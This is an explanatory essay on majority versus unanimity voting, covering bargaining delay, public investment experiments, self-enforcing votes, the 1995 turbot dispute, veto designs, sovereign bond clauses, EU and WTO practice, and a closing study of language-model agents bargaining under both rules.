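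The messages fit this explanation. Under majority rule, proposers were 16 percentage points more likely to wait for $48, and 20 points more likely to wait for $96, when the group had talked about equality. They were at least 30 points more likely to wait when the group had mentioned the larger surplus. Under unanimity, where students could already count on an equal share, neither topic was associated with more waiting. When groups discussed the risk that the game might end, proposers waited less under both rules.

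These are correlations from about 90 opening rounds for each combination of rule and surplus. The students who brought up the larger surplus may have already wanted to wait. Still, the correlations suggest that a majority waits more readily when its members trust one another to share later.

### Investing instead of waiting

A group can also give up money now by investing it. Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2012), in *Legislative Bargaining and the Dynamics of Public Investment*, studied committees of five that had 20 units to spend in each round. A committee could give the units to individual members or put them into a public good that, like a road, lasted from round to round. In every round, each member received twice the square root of the accumulated stock, so a stock of 100 gave each member 20 units. The committee could also turn the stock back into private payments. If a vote failed,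 each member got 4 units and the committee invested nothing that round.

The same fear of exclusion discourages investment under majority rule. A unit spent on the public good benefits all five members, but a proposer who needs three votes has to consider only three of them. The next proposer may also turn the stock into payments for a different coalition.

A majority stops investing when the stock reaches about 30. At that point, one more unit pays each member about 0.18 in the current round, or 0.55 for a coalition of three. In the next round a committee can cash that unit in, and each member can expect a fifth of it. With δ = 0.75, this is worth 0.75 × 3/5 = 0.45 to the three members. The total is 1, the same as the unit would be worth as a private payment now. For all five members, the unit is worth 0.92 + 0.75 = 1.67, so under unanimity investment continues until the stock reaches 400,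 which is also the best level for the group as a whole.

Battaglini and colleagues tested the model with 90 students at the California Institute of Technology, 30 under each of three rules. After each round, the game had a three-in-four chance of continuing. The table shows the stock after ten rounds. A committee that invested everything in every round would have had 200.

| Rule | Predicted stock | Median stock observed |
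|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1.4 | 12.5 |
| 3 of 5 | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| 5 of 5 | 72 | 63.1 |

Committees under unanimity built up about twice as much stock as those under majority rule, even though they passed only 69 per cent of the proposals put to a vote, compared with 84 per cent under majority rule. A failed vote did fairly little harm here, since the members still received their 4 units each and kept the existing stock.

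The figures for round ten are uncertain because few majority committees played that long. Majority rule differs statistically significantly from each of the other two rules only in the first six rounds, while the difference between one of five and unanimity is significant in every round. Unanimity also fell far short of the best outcome. Its committees typically invested everything in the first two rounds and then slowed sharply. The model predicts slow investment even under unanimity, because proposers divert some of the money to their own districts before the stock reaches its final level.

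*The Political Economy of Public Debt* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2020) describes a later experiment in which a legislature bargained over a public good and payments to districts in two periods, and could borrow in the first. Larger required majorities led to more investment and less debt, but they also caused significant delays in reaching agreement. A group may therefore have to accept some wasteful delay to get decisions that take better account of the future.

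### What a failed round mainly brings

Someone choosing a rule should ask whether a failed round is mainly a loss or mainly a chance of something better. To answer that, they need to estimate what waiting is worth to the whole group, allowing for the risk that no agreement will follow.

If the towns have a builder whose price rises every month and no prospect of a better one, waiting is worth less than the 90 units they could divide now. Delay then only hurts them, and the only argument for unanimity is that it protects members. If waiting is worth between 90 and 162 units, a coalition of five will settle even though the group as a whole would gain by waiting. Above 162 units, the five can also gain by waiting, but they may still settle if each expects the others to.

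The size of the gain from waiting also matters. In the experiments with a fixed surplus, unanimity sometimes cost groups about 15 per cent of the money. A possible gain of 5 per cent would not justify that cost, but a chance to double the surplus might.

The towns may also be able to remove the conflict without requiring everyone's consent to every plan. Suppose the three members in the first example commit in advance to divide any surplus equally. Each then compares $8 now with an average of $10.67 from waiting, so they would wait even under majority rule. A group could use unanimity once, to fix the shares, and let a majority decide when to settle. Eraslan and Merlo note that binding contracts would solve the problem, even if members committed only to a particular coalition. A contract between two of the three members would lead them to wait when waiting is efficient, but it would still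 exclude the third. In many real negotiations, such contracts are not available.

The test also assumes that the members agree about the odds. If eight towns think the price of electricity has peaked and the ninth expects it to double, a unanimity rule makes the eight wait for the ninth. A holdout could also fake that optimism to demand a larger share. One way to check is to offer that town a fixed percentage of whatever the dam earns. If it really expects the price to rise, it should value the offer more than its neighbours do.

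## Whether outvoted members will accept the result

In every model so far, a plan took effect once enough members had voted for it. That assumption is reasonable for a town council, which can call on courts and police. But nobody can easily compel a sovereign state to carry out a decision it voted against. The state may leave the group, ignore the decision or fight. If the plan needs that state's cooperation, it can fail even after a majority has approved it.

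### Votes that nobody can enforce

In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2003; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006), Maggi and Morelli asked which decision rule serves a group best when members obey a decision only if it is in their own interest. They wanted to explain why bodies such as NATO and the World Trade Organization decide by unanimity, although in their model a lower threshold is almost always better if someone can enforce the result.

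In their model, the same members vote each period on a new proposal for collective action, which works only if every member takes part. The nine towns, for example, might vote each season on a common water level that any town can undo by opening its own sluice. Each member knows privately whether it would gain or lose from the proposal, and decides whether to take part after seeing the result of the vote. All members are equally likely to be on the losing side, and losing today doesn't make a member more likely to lose next time.

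Suppose, as in an earlier example, that each supporter of a proposal gains 2 units and each opponent loses 5. If everyone obeys the vote, the best rule is to require seven of the nine votes. But if the towns vote only once and nobody can enforce the result, an outvoted town will refuse to take part, because it would lose 5 units by taking part and nothing by refusing. The best the towns can do then is act only when all nine vote yes. This rule needs no enforcement, because a town that voted yes also wants to take part, as long as it expects the others to.

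Repeated meetings give an outvoted town a reason to obey. Maggi and Morelli assume that if any member refuses to take part, the group never acts together again. A member therefore compares its loss now, L, with what it expects to gain from membership in each later period, U. The discount factor δ is now the present value of one unit received in the next period. The future gains are worth δU + δ²U + δ³U and so on, so the member complies if

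L ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × U, or equivalently δ ≥ L/(L + U).

A member who loses 2 now and gains 0.5 in each later period will accept the result only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.8. At that value, the future gains are worth 4 × 0.5 = 2, which equals the loss. If δ is 0.7, they are worth only about 1.2, and the member refuses.

The value of δ depends on more than patience. A government that expects to lose office soon has less interest in later votes, and members of a group that rarely votes wait longer for any gain from them. If a gain of 1 next year is worth 0.9 now, δ is 0.9 for a group that votes every year but 0.59 for one that votes every five years. With the same loss and gain per vote, a member of the first group may comply when a member of the second would not.

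Punishing an offender by ending all cooperation also hurts the members who obeyed, so they would be tempted to forgive the offender. Maggi and Morelli suggest expelling it instead. Expulsion hurts the offender just as much, so the condition for obeying the vote stays the same. The threat is more believable because expulsion hurts the other members much less.

### Why a slightly higher threshold does not help

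Maggi and Morelli prove that if δ is at or above a critical value, the group can use the rule that would be best with full enforcement, and that otherwise the best rule is unanimity. No voting threshold between those two is ever best.

A higher threshold makes a member less likely to be on the losing side but doesn't reduce its loss when that happens. A town that loses 5 units is as tempted to refuse when eight neighbours outvoted it as when seven did. Moving away from the best threshold also reduces the future gains that give the town a reason to obey. Only unanimity removes the temptation, because nobody is outvoted.

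The table applies the condition to the nine towns, assuming that each town favours any proposal with probability 0.8, independently of the others.

| Rule | Average gain per town per vote | Lowest δ at which outvoted towns comply |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 8 of 9 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 9 of 9 | 0.27 | any |

If δ is 0.85, the towns have to use unanimity, which gives up about two thirds of what a seven-of-nine rule would bring them. Eight of nine is the rule that eliminates delay in Miettinen and Vanberg's model of binding demands, but here it is as hard to sustain as simple majority. A group that lowers its threshold from nine votes to eight to avoid holdouts therefore has the new problem of getting the ninth member to comply.

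This result depends on the proposals being fixed. If supporters could soften a plan to win an eighth vote, the one remaining opponent might also lose less, and a higher threshold would then make compliance easier.

### When majority rule can survive

Maggi and Morelli find that majority rule is easier to sustain when members usually agree, because membership is then more valuable and an outvoted member has more to lose by refusing the result. If each town still favoured 80 per cent of proposals but the towns nearly always agreed with one another, the lowest δ for seven of nine would fall from 0.87 to about 0.76. Unanimity would also work well in such a group, so the choice of rule would matter less.

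A group can also vary the rule with the stakes, using majority rule for some issues and unanimity for others. If membership under this mixed system is worth 0.5 per period and δ is 0.8, members will accept losses of up to 2. The group can then decide an issue by majority if no opponent would lose more than 2, and require unanimity otherwise. Maggi and Morelli point to the European Union, which keeps unanimity for sensitive issues such as foreign policy and the admission of new members.

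Compensation reduces the loss that an outvoted member has to accept, but the members who promised to pay may refuse once the plan has gone ahead. If they pay in advance, the outvoted member can take the money and still refuse to take part. Generous payments also encourage dishonest votes. Suppose the towns promise 3 units to each town that votes no on a plan that passes. A town that favours the plan would then do better, on average, by voting no and hoping that the plan passes without its vote. In this example, the largest flat payment that avoids this problem is about 0.9 units, which lowers the required δ only from 0.87 to 0.84.

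In Maggi and Morelli's extension of the model, a group that chooses which new members to admit may also move from unanimity to majority rule, but should never move back. Because the group can turn candidates down, new ones can only make membership more valuable. The European Union and the International Standards Organization both moved from unanimity to majority rule. However, a group would also make this change if it grew and unanimity became too slow, so the two cases don't show that compliance was the reason.

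Some plans can go ahead without every member, as when the European Union adopted a common currency and the United Kingdom stayed out. Maggi and Morelli show that the members in favour of such a plan can proceed by themselves if there are enough of them, even when nobody can enforce a vote. This works best if those who stay out don't share in the benefits, because otherwise even a supporter may prefer to let the others do the work.

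### Members who always lose

All of this assumes that today's losers can expect to win later. A town downstream of the others might lose from every proposal to hold back water. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) proves that patience can't get a party to go along with a proposal that keeps returning if the party can always do better by blocking it. Suppose the party gets 1 unit per period if it blocks and nothing if it goes along. With a discount factor of δ, blocking is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total and going along is worth 0, so more patience (a higher δ) makes blocking more attractive.

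Adding members makes acceptance more likely when the disadvantaged role rotates, because each member has more future proposals to look forward to, but less likely when the proposal never changes, because each additional member might block it.

Members also differ in how much they need the group. A powerful state that would do well outside it is harder to punish and so more likely to defy a vote. Maggi and Morelli did not extend their model to this case, but they expect the best rule would sometimes give only the powerful members a veto. That would secure their compliance but would leave the weaker members without the same protection.

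### One-off disputes

When the parties will never deal with one another again, they have no future gains to protect, so δ is effectively zero. A party then accepts a decision only if accepting leaves it at least as well off as resisting would.

Suppose three states dispute land worth 90 units, and each could secure 20 by fighting, after paying for the war. Two of them vote to take 45 each and leave the third with nothing. The third would do better by fighting, so the vote doesn't settle the dispute. If war follows, the other two each get 20 instead of the 35 they could have had by leaving 20 for the third.

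More generally, a member that can secure a payoff w by fighting has a reason to fight any division that gives it less than w. This option protects the member even under majority rule because it can still fight after losing the vote, whereas a disagreement payoff is lost once the others reach an agreement.

Majority rule can still produce peace if the two states foresee the war and leave the third its 20 units, or if the rules guarantee each member a minimum share. But the two states have to know w, and the third state has a reason to exaggerate it. If they wrongly dismiss its threats as a bluff, they find out only when it fights. Under unanimity the third state can exaggerate too, but it can also warn the others by voting no before anyone tries to impose a division.

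Unanimity does not guarantee peace either. If each state expects to get 35 units from a war, no division of 90 will satisfy all three. The value of w also depends on who fights whom. A state that could secure 20 against one rival might secure only 5 against two allies. The majority could then impose a very unequal division without provoking a war.

### The turbot dispute of 1995

In early 1995, members of the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) met to divide a catch limit of 27,000 tonnes of turbot, also called Greenland halibut. NAFO's *Report of the Special Meeting of the Fisheries Commission* (1995) gives the opposing arguments. The European Union, which belongs to NAFO as a single member, wanted shares based on catches in the previous three years. Canada claimed 75 per cent of the total and wanted NAFO to consider a longer period, arguing that the EU's recent catches went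 against scientific advice.

NAFO usually sought consensus on such decisions because members could object to them and opt out of them, according to a speech in the Canadian parliament on openparliament.ca. The speaker complained that Canada's fisheries minister had forced a vote against the advice of members who later supported him.

The vote gave Canada more than 16,000 tonnes and the EU about 3,400, according to *The turbot war*, published by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishworkers. The EU lodged a formal objection, which exempted it from the allocation, and set its own quota at 18,630 tonnes. Together, Canada and the EU now claimed more than 34,000 tonnes, well above the limit for all members. Canada declared a moratorium on turbot fishing, but the EU rejected it. ICSF also reports that Canadian patrol boats chased, fired on and captured the Spanish trawler *Estai* on 9 March.

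The two sides settled on 20 April. Under the European Community and Canada's *Agreed Minute* (1995), Canada would catch no more than 10,000 tonnes that year, and the EU could catch 5,013 tonnes from 16 April, in addition to what it had already taken. They also agreed to propose a split for later years in the area that accounted for 20,000 of the 27,000 tonnes, with the EU getting 10 tonnes for every 3 that went to Canada.

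So the outvoted member ended up with more than the vote had given it, and Canada with less. In return, Canada got stricter controls on fishing. The agreement called for independent observers on all vessels, satellite tracking on 35 per cent of them, and penalties that could include losing permission to fish. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Fish War Ends* says Canada had wanted such controls from the start.

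The EU's refusal fits the compliance condition. This was NAFO's first decision on how to share turbot, and the EU could expect the same argument to count against it in later years, so it had little reason to accept a loss now in the hope of winning later. It could also legally opt out of the decision. But one dispute can't show how often outvoted members refuse, and the EU might have accepted a smaller loss.

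### Agreements that everyone signed

Under unanimity no member is outvoted, but a member that voted yes may still defect later. Its costs may rise after the vote, or it may want to break the agreement while the others keep it.

Suppose all nine towns vote to treat their sewage. Each town's treatment costs it 3 units per period and brings every town 1 unit, so if all nine comply, each gains 9 − 3 = 6. But a town that secretly stops treating its sewage saves 3 and loses only 1, so it gains 2 by cheating. If the others notice after one period and the agreement collapses, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.25 to deter cheating. If the town can cheat for four periods before they notice, δ must be at least 0.71, so inspection matters even when the vote was unanimous.

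*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) gives a general version of this condition for two parties to a contract. If they deal with each other repeatedly and are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which both keep the contract. Reputation and third-party enforcement can also make compliance worthwhile.

A group that builds such enforcement can use majority rule where it would otherwise need unanimity. Suppose the towns could reliably collect a fine of 3 units from any town that defied a vote. Defiance would then save an outvoted town 2 units instead of 5, and the δ required for seven of nine would fall from 0.87 to 0.72. A fine that a town can refuse to pay would not lower the required δ, and a penalty that arrives years later would lower it much less.

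Poland's conduct after a vote in September 2015 shows that a member may fail to carry out a decision it voted for, and that enforcement may come late. The EU's governments decided by majority to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece. *Slovakia and Hungary v Council* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2017) lists four countries that voted against and one that abstained. Poland was not among them, so it voted in favour. That December it offered 100 places, but it never relocated anyone. The court ruled in *Commission v Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic* (2020) that Poland had broken EU law. By then the relocation scheme had been over for two and a half years, and the European Commission would have had to bring a further case to seek a fine.

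## Rules between majority and unanimity

Outvoted members are less of a problem for a group when there are few of them and each loses little from the decision. Groups usually limit the number of outvoted members by requiring more votes to pass a proposal.

### Counting who can be left out

Under a rule of q of n, a plan can leave out n − q members, and n − q + 1 members can block it. For the nine towns this gives:

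| Votes needed | Towns a plan can leave out | Towns needed to block it | Chance that the plan passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 99.96% |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 99.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 96% |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 81% |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 43% |

The last column assumes that the plan offers something to every town and that each of the eight responders accepts with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Each additional required vote protects one more town. The chance of passing barely changes between five votes and seven, then drops by 15 points at eight and another 38 at nine. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that binding demands no longer cause delay once the rule requires one vote fewer than unanimity, so their model also changes sharply between eight votes and nine, though for a different reason.

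Spare votes help only if the proposer makes acceptable offers to more responders than the rule requires. If a proposer who needs seven votes makes an acceptable offer to only six responders, all six must say yes, which happens 53 per cent of the time.

A higher threshold also makes expropriation less profitable. Suppose the winners take 1 unit from each outvoted town and share the proceeds equally. Each winner gets 0.8 units under a five-of-nine rule, 0.29 under seven of nine and 0.125 under eight of nine. At eight of nine, even a small legal bill would make the plan unprofitable. If the plan goes ahead anyway, the outvoted town still loses its whole unit.

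Three downstream towns with a common interest can protect themselves if the threshold is seven or more, but that also lets them hold out together. Seven of nine works well if those three need protection and no more than two towns would ever hold out jointly. If the three towns that need protection would also hold out, any threshold that protects them also lets them hold out, so the group has to change something other than the number of votes required.

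### A veto separate from a no vote

Under unanimity, a member who votes no to express a doubt about a plan also blocks it. This is a problem when members have information about whether the plan is good. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018) recommends letting each member choose between yes, no and veto. A plan passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it. A member with doubts can vote no, and a member whom the plan would harm can still stop it, but has to do so openly.

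Suppose three towns are voting on a new dam design that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each town has a private report from an engineer, which is right two times out of three. All three want to approve a good design and reject a bad one, and they dislike the two possible mistakes equally. If they pooled their reports and followed the majority, they would be right 74 per cent of the time.

Under unanimity, a town's vote matters only if the other two vote yes. If they do so only on favourable reports, a town with an unfavourable report should vote yes too, because when its vote matters, two of the three reports are favourable and the design is probably good. But if every town reasons this way, a yes vote is no longer evidence of a favourable report. In equilibrium, a town with an unfavourable report votes yes about 32 per cent of the time, and the group is right only 65 per cent of the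 time. That is about 88 per cent of what pooling would achieve, which seems to be what Bouton and colleagues mean by the 88 per cent they report for this example.

If the veto is separate from the vote, the town can vote no without blocking the proposal, which leaves the decision to the other two. The group is then right 74 per cent of the time, as often as if it had pooled the reports.

A town that would lose from any dam, however good the design, blocks the plan under both rules. The other towns' votes then make no difference, so they can vote as if no such town existed. Bouton and colleagues use this to prove that no member does worse under majority with a veto than under unanimity, even if the member already knows its own interests and has read its own report. The proof covers groups of any size, as long as the members who share a goal weigh the two mistakes in the same way. If some are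 more cautious than others, the claim rests on calculations for three members and results for large groups.

The proof compares the best equilibrium under each rule. Majority with a veto has a second equilibrium, which Bouton and colleagues consider less plausible, where nobody uses the ordinary no vote and the result is the same as under unanimity. The advantage also disappears if a single unfavourable report is nearly conclusive, because a town should then veto the plan as soon as it gets one. Honest discussion before the vote can have the same effect as the extra option, although members with vetoes may have more reason to mislead one another.

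A more important limitation for bargaining is that the plan in this model is fixed, so a town that likes it can't improve its share by blocking it. When towns are dividing 90 units, a town can improve its share by blocking, and a separate veto is as useful for that purpose as a no vote under unanimity. The rule therefore prevents honest doubts from defeating good plans but does nothing to stop towns from holding out for a larger share.

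Bouton and colleagues suggest a variant that might help with both. A plan would pass if a majority voted yes and no more than f members cast the strong objection. With f = 1, it would take two towns to block the dam. They compare this rule to the filibuster and conjecture, without proving it, that it would protect larger minorities while still using members' information well.

### Mistakes in the laboratory

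In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016), the same economists describe an experiment at the University of Bonn with groups of nine students. A computer chose a blue jar or a red jar and privately showed each student one ball from it. The group then voted on the jar's colour, and everyone earned more if the group was right. Choosing blue stood for adopting a plan, and choosing red stood for keeping the status quo.

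In one setting, 70 per cent of the balls in each jar matched the jar's colour. In the other, the blue jar held 99 blue balls and one red, while the red jar held only 30 red balls out of 100, so a red ball was almost proof that the jar was red. The table shows how often groups chose the wrong jar in the last 25 of 50 rounds.

| Rule | Both colours equally informative | Red ball nearly conclusive |
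|---|---|---|
| Majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| The same rule, labelled as abstention | 36.3% | 15.7% |

Majority with a veto performed nearly as well as the better of the other two rules in both settings (the difference between 13.3 and 10.0 per cent is not statistically significant). That makes it useful for a body that decides many kinds of question and can't pick a new rule for each. Under unanimity, nearly all the mistakes in the first setting were failures to choose blue when the balls favoured it. Some students with a red ball always blocked, and too few of the others voted in a way that made up for it.

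The last row describes the same rule with different labels. The students' options were "blue", "abstain" and "red", where "red" was the veto and "abstain" counted as an ordinary no. In the first setting, students with a red ball used the veto 28 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent under the original labels. If five of the nine students have a blue ball, four have a red one, and all act independently at the observed rates, the chance that nobody blocks falls from 89 per cent to 21 per cent. A group that adopts this rule should therefore give the veto its own name and keep "no" for ordinary opposition.

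The experiment doesn't test what happens when members' interests conflict. The students all wanted the same thing, and they had nothing to divide.

The United Nations Security Council arrived at something similar through practice. A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and each of the five permanent members has a veto. Read literally, the Charter also requires all five to vote in favour, but the Council doesn't count a permanent member's abstention as a veto. Bouton and colleagues cite a count in which 300 of the 1,068 resolutions between 1946 and 1997 passed without the explicit support of all five. In December 1973, Resolution 344 passed with all five abstaining. Permanent members therefore do use the option to abstain, but these figures don't establish that the resolutions were wise or that all 300 would have failed without that option. Some of the abstaining governments might have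 voted yes if the only alternative had been a veto.

### When only one member has a veto

The argument for a separate veto assumes that every member who might need a veto has one. Giving a veto to only one member has a very different effect on how a group divides money.

Suppose three members divide a surplus of 1 by majority, but a plan also needs the vote of one particular member. Each is equally likely to propose. Let v be what the veto player expects and a what each of the others expects, so v + 2a = 1. When the veto player proposes, it pays one of the others δa and keeps the rest. When one of the others proposes, it has to pay the veto player δv. The veto player therefore expects

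v = (1/3)(1 − δa) + (2/3)δv,

which gives v = (2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ). If half the surplus disappears after a failed round, the veto player expects 43 per cent. If only a twentieth disappears, it expects 84 per cent and the other two expect 8 per cent each. Every coalition has to include the veto player, while the other two compete for the remaining place, so when waiting is cheap they are in a very weak position. If all three had a veto, each would expect a third.

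Kagel, Sung and Winter tested these two rates of loss in the laboratory in *Veto power in committees* (2010). Sung's *Dissertation abstract* (2007) reports that committees with a veto player took longer to decide than those without one, which the theory does not predict. The delay arose partly because veto players' proposals attracted less agreement than other members' proposals. Veto players also held out for larger shares when they voted, while members without a veto were the most willing to compromise. Members had the most power when they could both veto and propose, so Sung suggested restricting veto players' right to make proposals, for example by limiting their ability to chair committees.

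A veto can be worth even more if the group meets repeatedly and each decision stands until the next one replaces it. Suppose the veto player has 30 units, the second member has 40 and the third has 30, and all three care only about the current round. The veto player can propose to take all 40 from the second member and leave the third at 30. The third member has no reason to object. In the next round, the second member has nothing to lose, so it will vote to let the veto player take the third member's 30 as well, which leaves the veto player with all 100 units.

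Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, finds that this process is slower when members are more patient, because a partner then demands a larger share to make up for the bargaining power it will lose. In the equilibrium he studies, the veto player still ends up with almost everything. Giving the veto player fewer chances to propose delays this outcome but does not prevent it, while letting only the other members propose does prevent it. In his laboratory experiments, veto players' shares also grew over time, and grew faster in less patient committees.

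The theoretical result doesn't always hold. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* describes an equilibrium in which the members without a veto protect each other if they are patient and start with large enough shares, because each knows that helping to take the other's share would leave its own exposed next time. A group that gives one powerful member a veto to secure its cooperation should still think carefully about letting that member write the plans too.

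### Limiting what a majority may decide

Another approach leaves the voting threshold alone and restricts which plans are allowed. Protecting each party's holdings prevents expropriation, and guaranteeing each party a minimum share of the gain prevents exclusion.

Suppose the nine towns decide by simple majority on the 90 units from the dam, with δ = 0.9, and every plan must give each town at least 4.5 units. A town still needs 9 units to vote for a plan, because its average prospects haven't changed. The proposer gives 9 units to each of four partners and 4.5 to each of the other four towns, and keeps 36. If a plan needs seven of nine votes and there is no minimum, the proposer also keeps 36, but two towns get nothing. The minimum therefore reduces risk slightly more than requiring two additional votes does, and a plan still needs only five votes.

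If the minimum is 9 units, the proposer keeps 18 and every other town gets 9. Unanimity produces the same division in this model, but with the minimum no single town can block it.

If a majority can abolish the guarantee, the towns are no better protected than they were without it, so repealing it should require the consent of every town it protects. The group also needs to know the size of the surplus. Otherwise, a proposer can hide 30 units in inflated building contracts and satisfy a rule about percentages while leaving the others with little.

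For plans that harm some members, the minimum can be compensation. In the earlier example, a treatment plant would give eight towns 3 units each and leave the ninth 1 unit worse off. If a majority may build it only after paying the ninth town's assessed loss, the plant goes ahead and the ninth town receives 1 unit. It can't use a veto to demand the 24 units the other towns would gain. This answers Guttman's objection to unanimity without letting the majority impose a loss.

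The outcome then depends on how losses are assessed. If the ninth town names its own loss, it can claim 20 units instead of 1, and the others will still gain by paying. If it claims 30, they will abandon the plant. If all nine towns can claim losses from the dam, their claims may together exceed the 90 units it brings in. Tying a minimum to claimed losses rewards exaggeration, so the holdout problem returns in another form.

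An independent assessor can prevent exaggerated claims if the loss is visible, such as flooded land with a market price. For less visible losses, the group can check some claims at random. Suppose it checks a quarter of them, corrects any false ones and fines the town for each unit of exaggeration. A town that claims an extra unit then gets it three times out of four, so the fine has to be more than 3 units to make honesty worthwhile.

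Compensation may also work better when no single member has a veto. In *Policy Experimentation in Committees*, Anesi and Bowen study a committee that repeatedly chooses between a safe policy and a risky reform. Under any rule that gives no member a veto, even small transfers between members can support an equilibrium in which the committee experiments as much as it should. When some members have a veto, the transfers must be larger. Anesi and Bowen show that such an equilibrium exists, but members may not reach it.

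Buchanan and Tullock recommended using different thresholds for different questions. This works only if the members agree which question they are voting on, and it lets a member use its veto on one subject to win something on another.

### Collective action clauses in sovereign bonds

When a government can't pay its debts, its creditors often do better by accepting smaller payments than by fighting over a default. But a creditor who refuses may hope to be paid in full after the others have agreed. Bonds governed by New York law traditionally required every holder's consent to change the payment terms, while English-law bonds let a majority decide. Agranov and colleagues give this contrast as a reason for comparing the two rules.

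In 2003, Mexico issued New York-law bonds with a collective action clause, which let holders of 75 per cent of a bond issue change the payment terms for all its holders. Such clauses soon became standard, but a fund could still buy just over a quarter of one small issue and block changes to its terms. In 2014, the International Capital Market Association published a model clause that lets a government count the votes on several issues together. A single 75 per cent vote then binds all holders of those issues, provided that every holder gets the same offer, so the majority cannot exclude anyone from the deal.

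Argentina's two debt restructurings show the difference collective action clauses can make. The country defaulted in 2001, and by 2010 holders of about 93 per cent of the debt had accepted new terms. Most of the old bonds had no such clauses, however, and the remaining creditors fought in court until a settlement in 2016. In 2020, holders of about 93.5 per cent of different bonds accepted an exchange, and the clauses bound enough of the other holders to raise the total to about 99 per cent.

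The terms and the creditors were different in 2020, so the comparison can't show that the clauses produced a better deal. The clauses did bind creditors who had not agreed. They also led to a new dispute, as creditors objected that Argentina might choose which bond issues to count together after seeing the votes. Bondholders are an unusually easy case for a rule of equal treatment, since each dollar of the same bond carries the same rights. The nine towns would first have to agree on what equal treatment means for a town that loses its mill.

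### The European Union

In the European Union, most legislation needs the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. Up to twelve governments can therefore be outvoted. Blocking a law requires at least four governments, so the three largest countries can't block one alone. Tax is among the subjects that still require unanimity.

Miettinen and Vanberg quote a January 2019 statement in which the European Commission complained that unanimity had blocked important tax and single-market proposals for years. In September 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called again for qualified majority voting in some areas, including foreign policy. But the governments can extend qualified majority voting only unanimously, so any country that wants to keep its veto can do so.

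The split between the two rules has also led governments to bargain across subjects. In December 2022, Hungary dropped its opposition to an €18 billion loan for Ukraine and a minimum corporate tax. At about the same time, the other governments reduced the EU funding they were withholding from Hungary to €6.3 billion, from €7.5 billion. The timing suggests an exchange but doesn't prove one.

Governments also argue about which rule applies. Until December 2025, EU members had to agree unanimously every six months to keep Russia's central bank assets frozen. The EU then froze them indefinitely, over the objections of Hungary and Slovakia, under an emergency provision that needs only a qualified majority. A veto offers less protection if the majority can choose a legal basis that doesn't require unanimity.

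Schulz and König (2000) studied proposals from 1984 to 1995 and found that the EU decided faster under qualified majority voting. Some of that difference probably arose because governments kept unanimity for the questions they cared about most, which would be slow to settle under any rule. Comparing the same subject before and after a treaty changed its voting rule would be fairer, but the treaties often changed the European Parliament's powers at the same time.

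The EU also has a version of the separate veto for foreign policy. Since the Treaty of Amsterdam (1997), a government can abstain "constructively" without blocking a decision, unless more than a third of the members do so. Bouton and colleagues point out that this is majority with a veto under a different name. It is also close to the labelling that did badly in Bonn, because a government vetoes a proposal by casting an ordinary vote against it.

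### The World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization, with 166 members, decides by consensus: a proposal passes if no member present formally objects. Bouton and colleagues treat this as equivalent to unanimity, since one objection is enough to block a proposal. The organisation's founding agreement allows a majority vote when consensus fails, but members almost never hold one.

Some of the resulting deadlocks have lasted for years. The United States refused to approve new judges for the WTO's appeal court, the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019. In February 2024, India blocked the addition of an investment agreement that more than 120 members supported.

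Members have responded by going ahead without the objectors where they can. In 2020, a group including the European Union and China set up its own appeal procedure, which binds only those who join. In 2022, the members adopted an agreement on fishing subsidies by consensus. It came into force in September 2025, after two thirds of them had ratified it, and it too binds only the countries that accept it. This approach avoids both holdouts and expropriation, but it can't help when a plan can't work without a member that refuses to join.

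A blocked decision does not always count against consensus. The United States objected to how the Appellate Body interpreted trade law, so it may have believed it was better off without a working court. If so, it was not a holdout as defined here, and it might have ignored the rulings of judges appointed over its objection. WTO rules already allow majority votes. Members avoid them, which fits Maggi and Morelli's account of groups that can't enforce their decisions, but this also means nobody can observe how many of the blocked agreements would have survived a vote.

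## What language-model agents do under the two rules

Companies have begun to use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to negotiate contracts and trades. Researchers call a model that acts for someone in this way an agent. If agents bargain in groups, somebody has to choose a decision rule for them too, and results from studies of students and governments may not apply to them.

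Direct evidence is scarce. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had a single model play all three members of a group. Each member represented a constituency and was instructed to get it the best payoff. One member, the proposer, chose the only final offer, and all three then voted on it. If the offer failed, each constituency received its disagreement payoff.

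### Twelve conflicts under both rules

Ali first used GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, in 18 games, each with eight possible plans. In six games the constituencies' interests were aligned, and the group always passed the best plan under either rule. In the other 12 their interests conflicted, and exactly one compromise would leave all three constituencies better off than no deal.

The proposer made an opening offer, the other two members replied with counteroffers, and the proposer then made its final offer. Ali ran this last stage twice, once showing the proposer only which plans the members had named and once also showing it their messages, so the 12 conflict games produced 24 final offers under each rule.

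Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 passed, and each left one constituency worse off than no deal. Two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone. At least one member voted no on each of the 15 majority deals, so the same ballots would have blocked them all under unanimity.

Averaged over all 18 games, the worst-off constituency received about 5 points more under unanimity, on a scale from 0 to 100. Since offers passed in only two conflict games, most of that gain probably came from preventing losses. Ali doesn't compare total payoffs, so the result can't show which rule produced more overall.

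Unanimity protected the members but almost never led them to the compromise, which was available in every game. Under unanimity, the two responders never proposed it in their 24 counteroffers, and the proposer put it to a vote in only two of 24 cases. In the nine failures under majority rule, the members also missed the compromise, which could easily have won two votes because it helps all three members. Showing the messages did not clearly change how much the proposer conceded.

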